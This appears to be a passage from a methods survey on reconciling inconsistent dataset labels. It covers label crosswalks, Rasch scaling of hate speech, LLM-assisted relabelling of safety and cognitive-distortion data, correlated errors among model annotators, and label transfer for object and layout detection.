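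Separate heads are also useful for comparing datasets, because they can all score the same text. Öhman and Koufakou's BRIGHTER head marked 70.8% of 2,765 BRIGHTER texts as fearful, while their GoEmotions head marked 7.6%. However, the two heads ranked the texts in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90). Most of the gap in fear rates seems to come from how common the fear label was in each head's training data. Across all 30 comparisons of heads, adjusting for label frequencies halved the average difference in predicted probability, from 0.193 to 0.096. Counting GoEmotions' "nervousness" as fear, as a crosswalk might, barely narrowed the gap for fear.

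For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER heads ranked texts differently, with a correlation of only 0.33 on BRIGHTER's texts, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. BRIGHTER's head ranked 103 texts in its top quarter that XED's ranked in its bottom quarter, and BRIGHTER's annotators had labelled 66 of them as surprise. Of the 28 texts with the opposite rankings, they had labelled only one as surprise. The BRIGHTER head had therefore learned something about its annotators' labels that the XED head had not.

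The choice of head can change a study's conclusion. Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets collected in 2016 and 2017 and found slightly more surprise in 2016 with the BRIGHTER head and slightly more in 2017 with the XED head. Both differences were too large to attribute to the sample of tweets. But the heads were trained on different kinds of text as well as different labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the label definitions.

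### A universal taxonomy of hate speech

In *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration*, Fillies and Paschke (2025) aim to replace specialized hate speech classifiers with a single one that covers many definitions. They combine the taxonomies of two English datasets. The first, from *Learning from the Worst*, has five types of hate and 29 target identities. The second, by Fanton and colleagues, has 5,000 hateful statements with ten target labels, such as "Muslim" and "LGBT+".

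They proceeded as follows:

1. Two people merged the taxonomies into a hierarchy of 23 classes and 43 leaves (labels with no subdivisions).
2. They converted the first dataset's labels so that each label also marks its parents. Hate against Black people, for example, also counts as hate based on skin colour.
3. They trained RoBERTa on this dataset, ran it on the second and looked for labels where its answers and the annotators' differed.
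4. They corrected the taxonomy and retrained the model.
5. They filled in labels that the second dataset lacked, such as the type of hate, with the model's predictions, and trained the model again on this dataset.

Step 3 is the most useful for anyone writing a crosswalk. The model had labelled 88% of the second dataset's "non-white" statements as "Black", because the taxonomy listed the two labels at the same level. Correcting this by making "Black" a subclass of "non-white" raised the F1 for "non-white" from 0.03 to 0.94, without making the model better at recognizing racism.

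The label "LGBT+" was harder to map. Fillies and Paschke had classed it as a movement, but the model labelled 82% of the "LGBT+" statements as hate against gay people and 17% as hate against trans people. They describe this as a mismatch in definitions and leave it unresolved. Treating "LGBT+" as a partial label that allows several sexualities and gender identities might have worked. They also had to drop the label "other", which has no counterpart because its meaning depends on the other labels in its list.

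After the second round of training, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.84 on an independent set of YouTube comments, about half of them hateful. It fell from 0.89 to 0.82 on the first dataset, even though the 14,900 hateful texts in this test must include most of those used for training. Fillies and Paschke consider the loss reasonable after complete retraining, but it suggests that the model partly forgot the first set of definitions.

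The study doesn't compare the universal classifier with specialized ones, so it doesn't show that it can replace them. The closest comparison is with the model before training on the second dataset. A simple classifier trained on both datasets with only the labels "hateful" and "not hateful" might have improved as much on the YouTube comments, which have no finer labels.

Scores on the two main datasets are also weak evidence of whether the model recognizes hate. Fillies and Paschke kept only the hateful texts from both and took the non-hateful ones from chats on Discord, a messaging platform. A model could separate the hateful texts from the non-hateful ones by style alone, which may be why the F1 for "hate" is 1.00 on both datasets.

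### Reconciling coreference datasets

Some tasks use annotations that a crosswalk can't rename because they aren't labels. Coreference annotators mark expressions in a text and link those that refer to the same person, thing or event. In *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) combined 12 English datasets of such links, many of them between expressions in different documents.

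The team converted all the datasets to one file format and split the text into tokens the same way, since some datasets had treated "hard-to-understand" as one token and others as five. They arranged every dataset into topics, subtopics and documents. NP4E and NIdent had no explicit links between documents, so the team created them, by hand for NIdent and with a rule for NP4E. The rule mainly joins two groups of expressions if at least two expressions in them match, not counting pronouns.

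The combined datasets keep their own annotation rules. Some mark only "Warren Jeffs", while others would mark "polygamist sect leader Warren Jeffs". Some include pronouns, and some link expressions that are only nearly identical in meaning, such as "DACA recipients" and "kids that have done nothing wrong". NP4E treats "an attack" as an entity, while most of the other datasets treat it as an event.

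NP4E and NIdent show how much such rules matter. They cover nearly the same news articles (94 and 93 documents), but NP4E has 6,559 marked expressions and NIdent has 12,988. NIdent still has 11,713 without the expressions that aren't linked to any other. Converting both datasets to one format doesn't reduce this difference.

Zhukova and colleagues tested a simple baseline that links expressions with the same main word. Its score for events ranged from 28.3 on a dataset with metaphors added to 83.0 on one built from Wikipedia links. They attribute the low scores partly to the annotation guidelines. The baseline scored 60.2 on NP4E and 56.8 on NIdent, but NP4E's links between documents come partly from matching words, which gives the baseline an advantage. They acknowledge that remaining inconsistencies may affect comparisons between datasets. The combined collection is therefore better for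 testing a system on each dataset separately than for calculating one average score.

### Measuring hate speech on a continuous scale

These methods all divide items into classes, but the project behind the Measuring Hate Speech dataset places each comment on a scale from supportive speech through neutral comments to calls for genocide. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For each comment, raters answered ten questions on topics such as insult, disrespect and violence, choosing from several ordered answers.

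The Rasch model combines these answers. It comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Kennedy and colleagues use a version that also takes account of the annotators:

ln (p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

- p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that annotator j gives comment n answer k on question i, and p<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the next lower answer.
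- θ<sub>n</sub> is the comment's hate speech score, which the model is meant to find.
- δ<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of the question. Few comments get a high rating for genocide, so that question is difficult.
- α<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's severity. More severe annotators need a more hateful comment before they give a high rating.
- τ<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of moving up from answer k−1 to answer k.

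For example, a comment might have a score of 1, a question a difficulty of 0.5 and a step a τ of 0. For a lenient annotator with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the higher of the two answers has a probability of 82%. For a severe annotator with a severity of 1, it is −0.5, and the probability is 38%. The two may well give different answers, but the model can still infer the same score from them, so annotators don't have to agree as long as each one is consistent.

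This could remove the mismatch that arises when one team's annotators are stricter than another's. But suppose two teams ask the same questions about different comments, with different annotators. Adding 2 to every comment's score and every annotator's severity in the second dataset leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the additions cancel out. The ratings therefore can't show whether the second team has more hateful comments and stricter annotators, or milder comments and more lenient annotators.

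Shared comments solve this problem, since a comment must have the same score in both datasets. Shared annotators solve it only if both datasets use the same questions, because the difficulties of new questions could shift along with the scores.

Kennedy and colleagues had to create such links within their own project. Each annotator rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a common reference set, and each ordinary comment went to about four annotators. These shared comments connect all the annotators in one network. The estimated reliability of the comment scores was 94%, which Kennedy and colleagues take to mean that the scale can separate five or six levels of hate.

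The model also assumes that all the questions measure the same thing and that everyone applies them in roughly the same order of severity. Two definitions that rank comments differently, as the emotion datasets did with surprise, would not fit on one scale. A moderator deciding what to delete also needs a cutoff, and different cutoffs would recreate narrow and broad definitions.

Few existing datasets could be added to such a scale as they are. Many contain only a final yes-or-no label, with no record of who gave which answer, and teams usually annotate different texts. Linking the datasets would require new ratings for a sample of comments from each.

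## Relabelling the data under one definition

A crosswalk can't tell which of the comments labelled "not toxic" are insults if the annotators never recorded it. Relabelling fills such gaps, because people or models judge every item again under a single definition. This is much more work than mapping old labels, so recent projects leave a large part of it to language models. A full procedure has five steps:

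1. Write the target definition, with a ruling on each point where the original guidelines conflict.
2. Have several people or models label every item without seeing its old label.
3. Accept the label where they agree.
4. Have experts decide the disputed items.
5. Have experts also label a random sample of the accepted items, without seeing the accepted labels.

Step 5 is easy to leave out because nobody disputes those items, but it is the only step that can reveal a mistake shared by everyone who took part in step 2.

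### Nine safety datasets under one taxonomy

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled nine safety datasets to build GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions. They aligned the datasets' categories into 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. This merger loses a distinction, because a job advertisement that excludes women is discriminatory without being hate speech. But it doesn't make labels contradict each other, since the team relabelled every item under the merged categories instead of converting the old labels.

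Three models from different developers (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked each item in GuardZoo safe or unsafe and named the categories it violated. The team accepted the models' answer if all three agreed on both points, which settled 20,133 items (62%). Most of the labels therefore came from models, although the paper calls the dataset "human-annotated". Human annotators labelled the other 12,327 items using the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

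Because all of GuardZoo's sources now share a definition, it also allows a test that the original datasets didn't. Mo and colleagues set aside everything from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and fine-tuned existing guard models on most of the remaining data. The table shows F1 for unsafe items.

| Guard model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, on the two held-out sources |
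|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.2 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 90.9 | 65.6 |

Scores rise from the first column to the second partly because fine-tuning teaches each guard GuardZoo's policy. Before fine-tuning, a guard loses points wherever its own policy differs from GuardZoo's.

The drop in the last column is harder to explain by differences in definition. Unsafe items are rarer in the held-out sources, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect recall, the share of unsafe items a model finds. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that Qwen3Guard-8B's recall also fell, from at least 84% in the familiar sources to at most about 35% in the held-out ones. Relabelling can remove a mismatch between definitions, but a model may still fail on texts unlike those it was trained on.

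### When the models share a mistake

Unanimous agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose three models each give the right yes-or-no answer on 90% of items. The table shows what happens if some items mislead all three and their other mistakes are independent.

| Correlation between two models' errors | Items accepted | Wrong labels among the accepted items |
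|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.14% |
| 0.21 | 79% | 3.0% |
| 0.47 | 86% | 5.8% |

As the models' errors become more correlated, the models agree more often and fewer items go to people for review. The process then appears to improve even though the accepted labels become less accurate.

The middle row uses the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured between the errors of ten language models acting as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 3.5 for ten judges and 2.1 for three. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

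Mo and colleagues chose models from different developers to reduce the biases of any single one. This probably helps, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. However, it also found this for more accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among accurate frontier models even from different providers.

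GuardZoo's models also had to agree on the categories. This would prevent many accidental agreements if models that were wrong tended to choose different wrong answers, but they may tend to choose the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

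The models may also make the same error because they apply the same definition, one that differs from the target definition. If all three label insults as safe although the target definition covers them, every insult gets a unanimous "safe" and no person sees it. GuardZoo would then still combine two definitions, the models' own for the items they agree on and the written one for the rest. The CourtGuard audit has a similar selection problem, because it reviewed only items where a system contradicted the existing label.

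The quality checks that Mo and colleagues report don't address this. The team reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations and sampled new work every day, but both checks covered the work of the human annotators, who handled only the disputed items. The paper reports no human check of the 20,133 accepted labels, and the table's error rates can't substitute for one because they are based on invented accuracies.

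Such a check would take much less work than 12,327 expert decisions. If experts labelled 500 randomly chosen accepted items and rejected 15 labels, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with AI in education, describes a smaller test that compares a model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples. That is enough to catch a model that misunderstands the task, but a model with a 3% error rate could still make no errors on 100 examples.

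Some projects drop disputed items instead of sending them to experts. *Unified Game Moderation* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to convert toxicity labels for game chat from one schema to another. Its score for toxic messages improved by 40%, to 79.12%, when the researchers kept only cases that both the human annotators and the model considered toxic. Removing disagreements will raise almost any measure of agreement, but it also removes the borderline messages, where two definitions are most likely to differ.

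### Harmonizing document layouts

Relabelling can also mean redrawing boxes. A layout detector draws boxes around the paragraphs, tables and other parts of a page, and datasets differ in where those boxes end. *How We Taught an AI Agent to Fix Our Training Data* (Krishnan, 2026), from the software company Unstructured, gives the example of one dataset with tight boxes around the text of each paragraph and another whose boxes include the surrounding white space.

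Li, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe the company's remedy in *Improving Layout Representation Learning Across Inconsistently Annotated Datasets via Agentic Harmonization*. The two datasets had 16 and 10 categories, only eight of which corresponded directly. A vision-language model examined each page and revised its existing boxes to fit a common standard. According to Krishnan, it could merge boxes, move their edges and change their categories, but it couldn't add or discard regions.

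The team fine-tuned a pretrained detector on the combined data with and without this step. They scored table structure with TEDS, which compares the rows, columns and cells of an extracted table with those of the correct one. A perfect match scores 1.

| Detector | Table TEDS |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, before mixing | 0.800 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixed data | 0.750 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmonized data | 0.814 |

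The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative. Krishnan reports that the architecture, computing budget and training settings were the same, so we can attribute the gain of 0.064 to the changed labels. The gain over the pretrained detector is only 0.014. Harmonization also raised the detection F-score from 0.860 to 0.883 and cut the average overlap between boxes from 0.043 to 0.016. The resulting detector was best of the three on 14 of 17 measures.

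Both the benchmark and the preference for tight boxes are Unstructured's own. *Why Fine-Tuning Object Detection for Documents Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that the company's software needs tighter boxes than those the pretrained detector had learned. Tight boxes leave less room to overlap, so this convention may account for part of the reduced overlap. A company that used the detector differently might prefer the large boxes.

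The same article shows that not every failure comes from labels. The engineers spent a week on poor results caused by a bug in the training software. The detector also lost some of its earlier abilities during fine-tuning, which they countered by mixing in some of its original training data. The training loss looked normal both with the bug and with the conflicting labels, so they couldn't use it to tell the two problems apart.

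### Transferring labels to a target dataset

Kennerley, Aviles-Rivero and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, convert the labels of several object detection datasets to the conventions of one target dataset. Their method, Label-Aligned Transfer, needs no written definition because it learns the conventions from the target's own annotations:

1. Train a separate detector on each dataset.
2. Run every detector on the other datasets' images, so that each image gets predicted boxes in every other dataset's style.
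3. Train a transfer model that combines these predictions with an image's original boxes to produce boxes in a chosen style. In training, the team shifts some original boxes and removes others so that the model can't just copy them.
4. Use the transfer model to relabel all the data in the target's style, and train the final detector on the result.

For example, Waymo draws one box around a cyclist and the bicycle. A detector trained on Cityscapes may detect the rider and bicycle separately but miss distant ones. The transfer model can use Waymo's box to locate a distant cyclist and the Cityscapes predictions to learn that the target needs two boxes. It also keeps classes from different datasets separate even if they share a name, whereas many label crosswalks mistakenly merge them.

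*Bridging Annotation Gaps*, an earlier version of the paper, reports average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds. The table compares the method with two simpler ones. The first uses only the target's data. The second also uses the other datasets' images, but replaces their original labels with pseudo-labels, which are the target detector's predictions.

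| Target | Other datasets | Target data only | Pseudo-labels | Label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | nuImages, Waymo | 55.2 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| nuImages | Cityscapes, Waymo | 39.2 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Waymo | Cityscapes, nuImages | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| ACDC | Cityscapes, BDD100K, SHIFT | 45.0 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes, ACDC, SHIFT | 57.2 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

*Mind the Gap* reports a gain of up to 8.4 points in its abstract, which matches the result for ACDC. That dataset has only 1,571 images, and the researchers chose the datasets paired with it because their classes mean much the same thing. The largest gain therefore has the least to do with differing class definitions, and pseudo-labels alone account for 5.7 of the 8.4 points. The first three rows are better evidence, because Waymo has three classes, Cityscapes eight and nuImages 24. In those rows, using the original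 labels adds 0.9 to 2.7 points over pseudo-labels alone.

An error analysis on Cityscapes supports this division of credit. Pseudo-labels and label transfer each reduced the AP lost to missed objects from 24.7 points to around 15.8. The AP lost to wrong classes rose from 5.7 points to 6.4 with pseudo-labels and fell to 5.4 with label transfer.

Large datasets gain little. The score on BDD100K, which has almost 70,000 images, fell by 1.1 points. With twice the training time, it was 0.4 points above a baseline trained on the shorter schedule. The results also depend on the detector. With the newer YOLOv11, the gain on ACDC was 0.7 points, or 2.3 with longer training. None of the experiments merges the datasets without adjusting their labels, so they don't measure how much harm the mismatch would have done.

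The method changes only the training labels. The final detector is still scored against the target dataset's own annotations, so the transfer model's mistakes can lower its score but can't make wrong answers count as right. Relabelling the test data as well removes this protection.

### Model-made labels for distorted thinking

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) replaced human labels in both training and test data. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as treating one failed interview as proof of never getting a job. The data were 2,530 texts from people seeking a therapist's advice, labelled for ten types of distortion. The original annotators had agreed on only 33.7% of the texts that two of them labelled.

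Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. Agreement between runs was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. But agreement between runs of one model is even weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between three different models, because a model that misinterprets "overgeneralization" will do so in every run. Kappa also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered kappa to 0.73, so a researcher could presumably increase agreement just by lowering it.

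They then trained a classifier on each set of labels and tested it on labels of the same kind. Because the two sets have different class frequencies, they corrected the scores for chance. If class k makes up a share p<sub>k</sub> of the labels, random guesses at those frequencies have an expected weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of

F1<sub>random</sub> = p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + …

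The corrected score has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κ<sub>F1</sub> = (F1 − F1<sub>random</sub>) / (1 − F1<sub>random</sub>)

| Task | F1, human labels | F1, GPT-4 labels | κ<sub>F1</sub>, human labels | κ<sub>F1</sub>, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a distortion? | 0.768 | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.571 |
| Which is the main one? | 0.384 | 0.559 | 0.257 | 0.438 |
| Which ones are there? | 0.311 | 0.575 | 0.138 | 0.348 |

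The correction is useful because raw F1 scores on labels with different frequencies aren't comparable. Sharma and colleagues recommend it for comparing results across datasets, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change in definition. In the example with 1,000 comments, the narrow detector has a κ<sub>F1</sub> of 0.43 on the broad labels, and the broad detector has 0.10 on the narrow ones, although both mismatches involve the same 200 insults. Ordinary Cohen's kappa is 0.41 in both cases because it accounts for how often the detector flags comments as well as how common the labels are.

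### Why a higher score can be circular

The classifier trained and tested on GPT-4's labels scored higher than the one trained and tested on people's labels. Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that consistent labels give a clearer training signal and help a model generalize. That may be true, but the test labels were also more consistent, which would raise the score even if the classifier were no better at recognizing distortions.

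Suppose a program labels a text "overgeneralization" whenever it contains "always" or "never". The labels would be perfectly consistent, and a classifier could learn them almost without error. The classifier would still flag "I always enjoy my walks" and miss "One failed interview means I'm unemployable." A high score shows that the labels can be predicted from the text, but not that they match the concept.

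*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much the choice of reference labels can affect a model's score, using 200 quotes and a codebook of 20 labels. Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.44 when the reference was the majority vote of people working alone. The same labels scored 0.79 when the reference came from people who had reviewed Llama's suggestions. The suggestions may have helped people notice things they would have missed, or people may have accepted them too readily, and the score can't show which. Against GPT-4's labels, Llama scored 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than Llama agreed with unassisted people.

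An expert who sees the models' answers before deciding a disputed item may lean towards one of them, and Mo and colleagues don't say whether GuardZoo's annotators saw those answers.

Testing each classifier on both kinds of labels would have been more informative than testing it only on the kind it was trained on. If the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels also predicted the human labels better than the one trained on human labels, that would support the claim that GPT-4's labels give a clearer training signal. The best reference would be a third set of labels from experts who agree with one another.

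Sharma and colleagues asked three experts, one of them a co-author, to choose between the two labels for 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed. The experts didn't know which label came from GPT-4, and their choices split almost evenly between the two sources. They agreed little with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.20), and one expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases. The researchers call the result inconclusive. They suggest that many of the texts describe events and feelings without stating a thought, so a therapist would have to ask further questions before naming a distortion. If so, the texts don't contain enough information to justify GPT-4's consistent answers.

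### Correct labels without evidence

A label can match the reference even when nothing in the source material justifies it. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studies this with language models that harmonize data from two brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia, COBRE and FBIRN. The "Dx" column contains diagnosis codes, but no document records whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right, and an agreement score would reward a lucky guess.

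The researchers therefore scored both the label a model proposed and the action it chose in each of 230 cases. The model could accept the mapping, look for more evidence, abstain or refer the case to a person. They ran each case with and without an earlier proposal for the model to check.

| Model | Proposal | Correct label | Correct action | Commitments the evidence didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
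| Gemma4-12B | Hidden | 85.7% | 40.9% | 37.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | Shown | 87.0% | 83.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden | 60.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shown | 72.6% | 37.4% | 35.2% |

Gemma's label score barely changed while its choice of action improved greatly. Qwen's label score rose by almost 13 points, but Qwen also made many more unsupported commitments. The comparison exaggerates Gemma's improvement somewhat, because a model can't object to a proposal it hasn't seen. An answer counted as correct if it matched a reference derived from the researchers' own rules, which no outside expert had checked.

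In one case from the study, a program that blocked unsupported mappings rejected Gemma's mapping of COBRE's diagnosis column, even though it was correct. This left all 157 participants, both patients and healthy controls, without a usable diagnosis code. The mapping matched the working labels for all of them, so blocking it looks wasteful in hindsight, but nobody could have known that from the files.

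A wrong mapping may not show up in later results either. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reversed every diagnosis in a dataset and retrained a classifier on the brain scans. Its AUC stayed the same, because a classifier can learn "healthy" under the name "schizophrenia" just as easily. The mistake would cause errors when someone merged that dataset with one that was coded correctly.

To test whether a system uses the evidence at all, the researchers made 58 pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. A program that always repeated its first answer scored 100% on the original cases and got none of the pairs right. They didn't run the language models on these pairs, so we don't know how well the models respond to changed evidence. The same test would suit any relabelling project. Changing one decisive detail of a comment, such as whether it names a protected group, should change its label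 under a hate speech definition.

### What relabelling costs

Relabelling replaces the original annotators' judgments. If a dataset records what people personally find hateful, those judgments are the data, and labels assigned under a common rule cannot substitute for them. A single stable label also hides uncertainty where annotators disagreed. On the texts about distorted thinking, both the original annotators and the later experts mostly disagreed, but the GPT-4 labels do not show this.

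Relabelling also means that a guard's score on GuardZoo's ToxicChat items can't be compared with published ToxicChat scores, even though the conversations come from the same dataset. A company whose policy differs from GuardZoo's 15 categories would have to relabel the items again, including the 12,327 that needed human input.

Most of this loss is avoidable, because each relabelled item already has both an old label and a new one. A table comparing the two would show how many items changed and in which direction. Health statisticians make similar comparisons when the classification of diseases changes. Mo and colleagues don't publish such a table for GuardZoo. If a relabelled dataset keeps the old label, the individual votes and a note of who or what decided each item, later researchers can score a model under either definition and check the accepted labels themselves.
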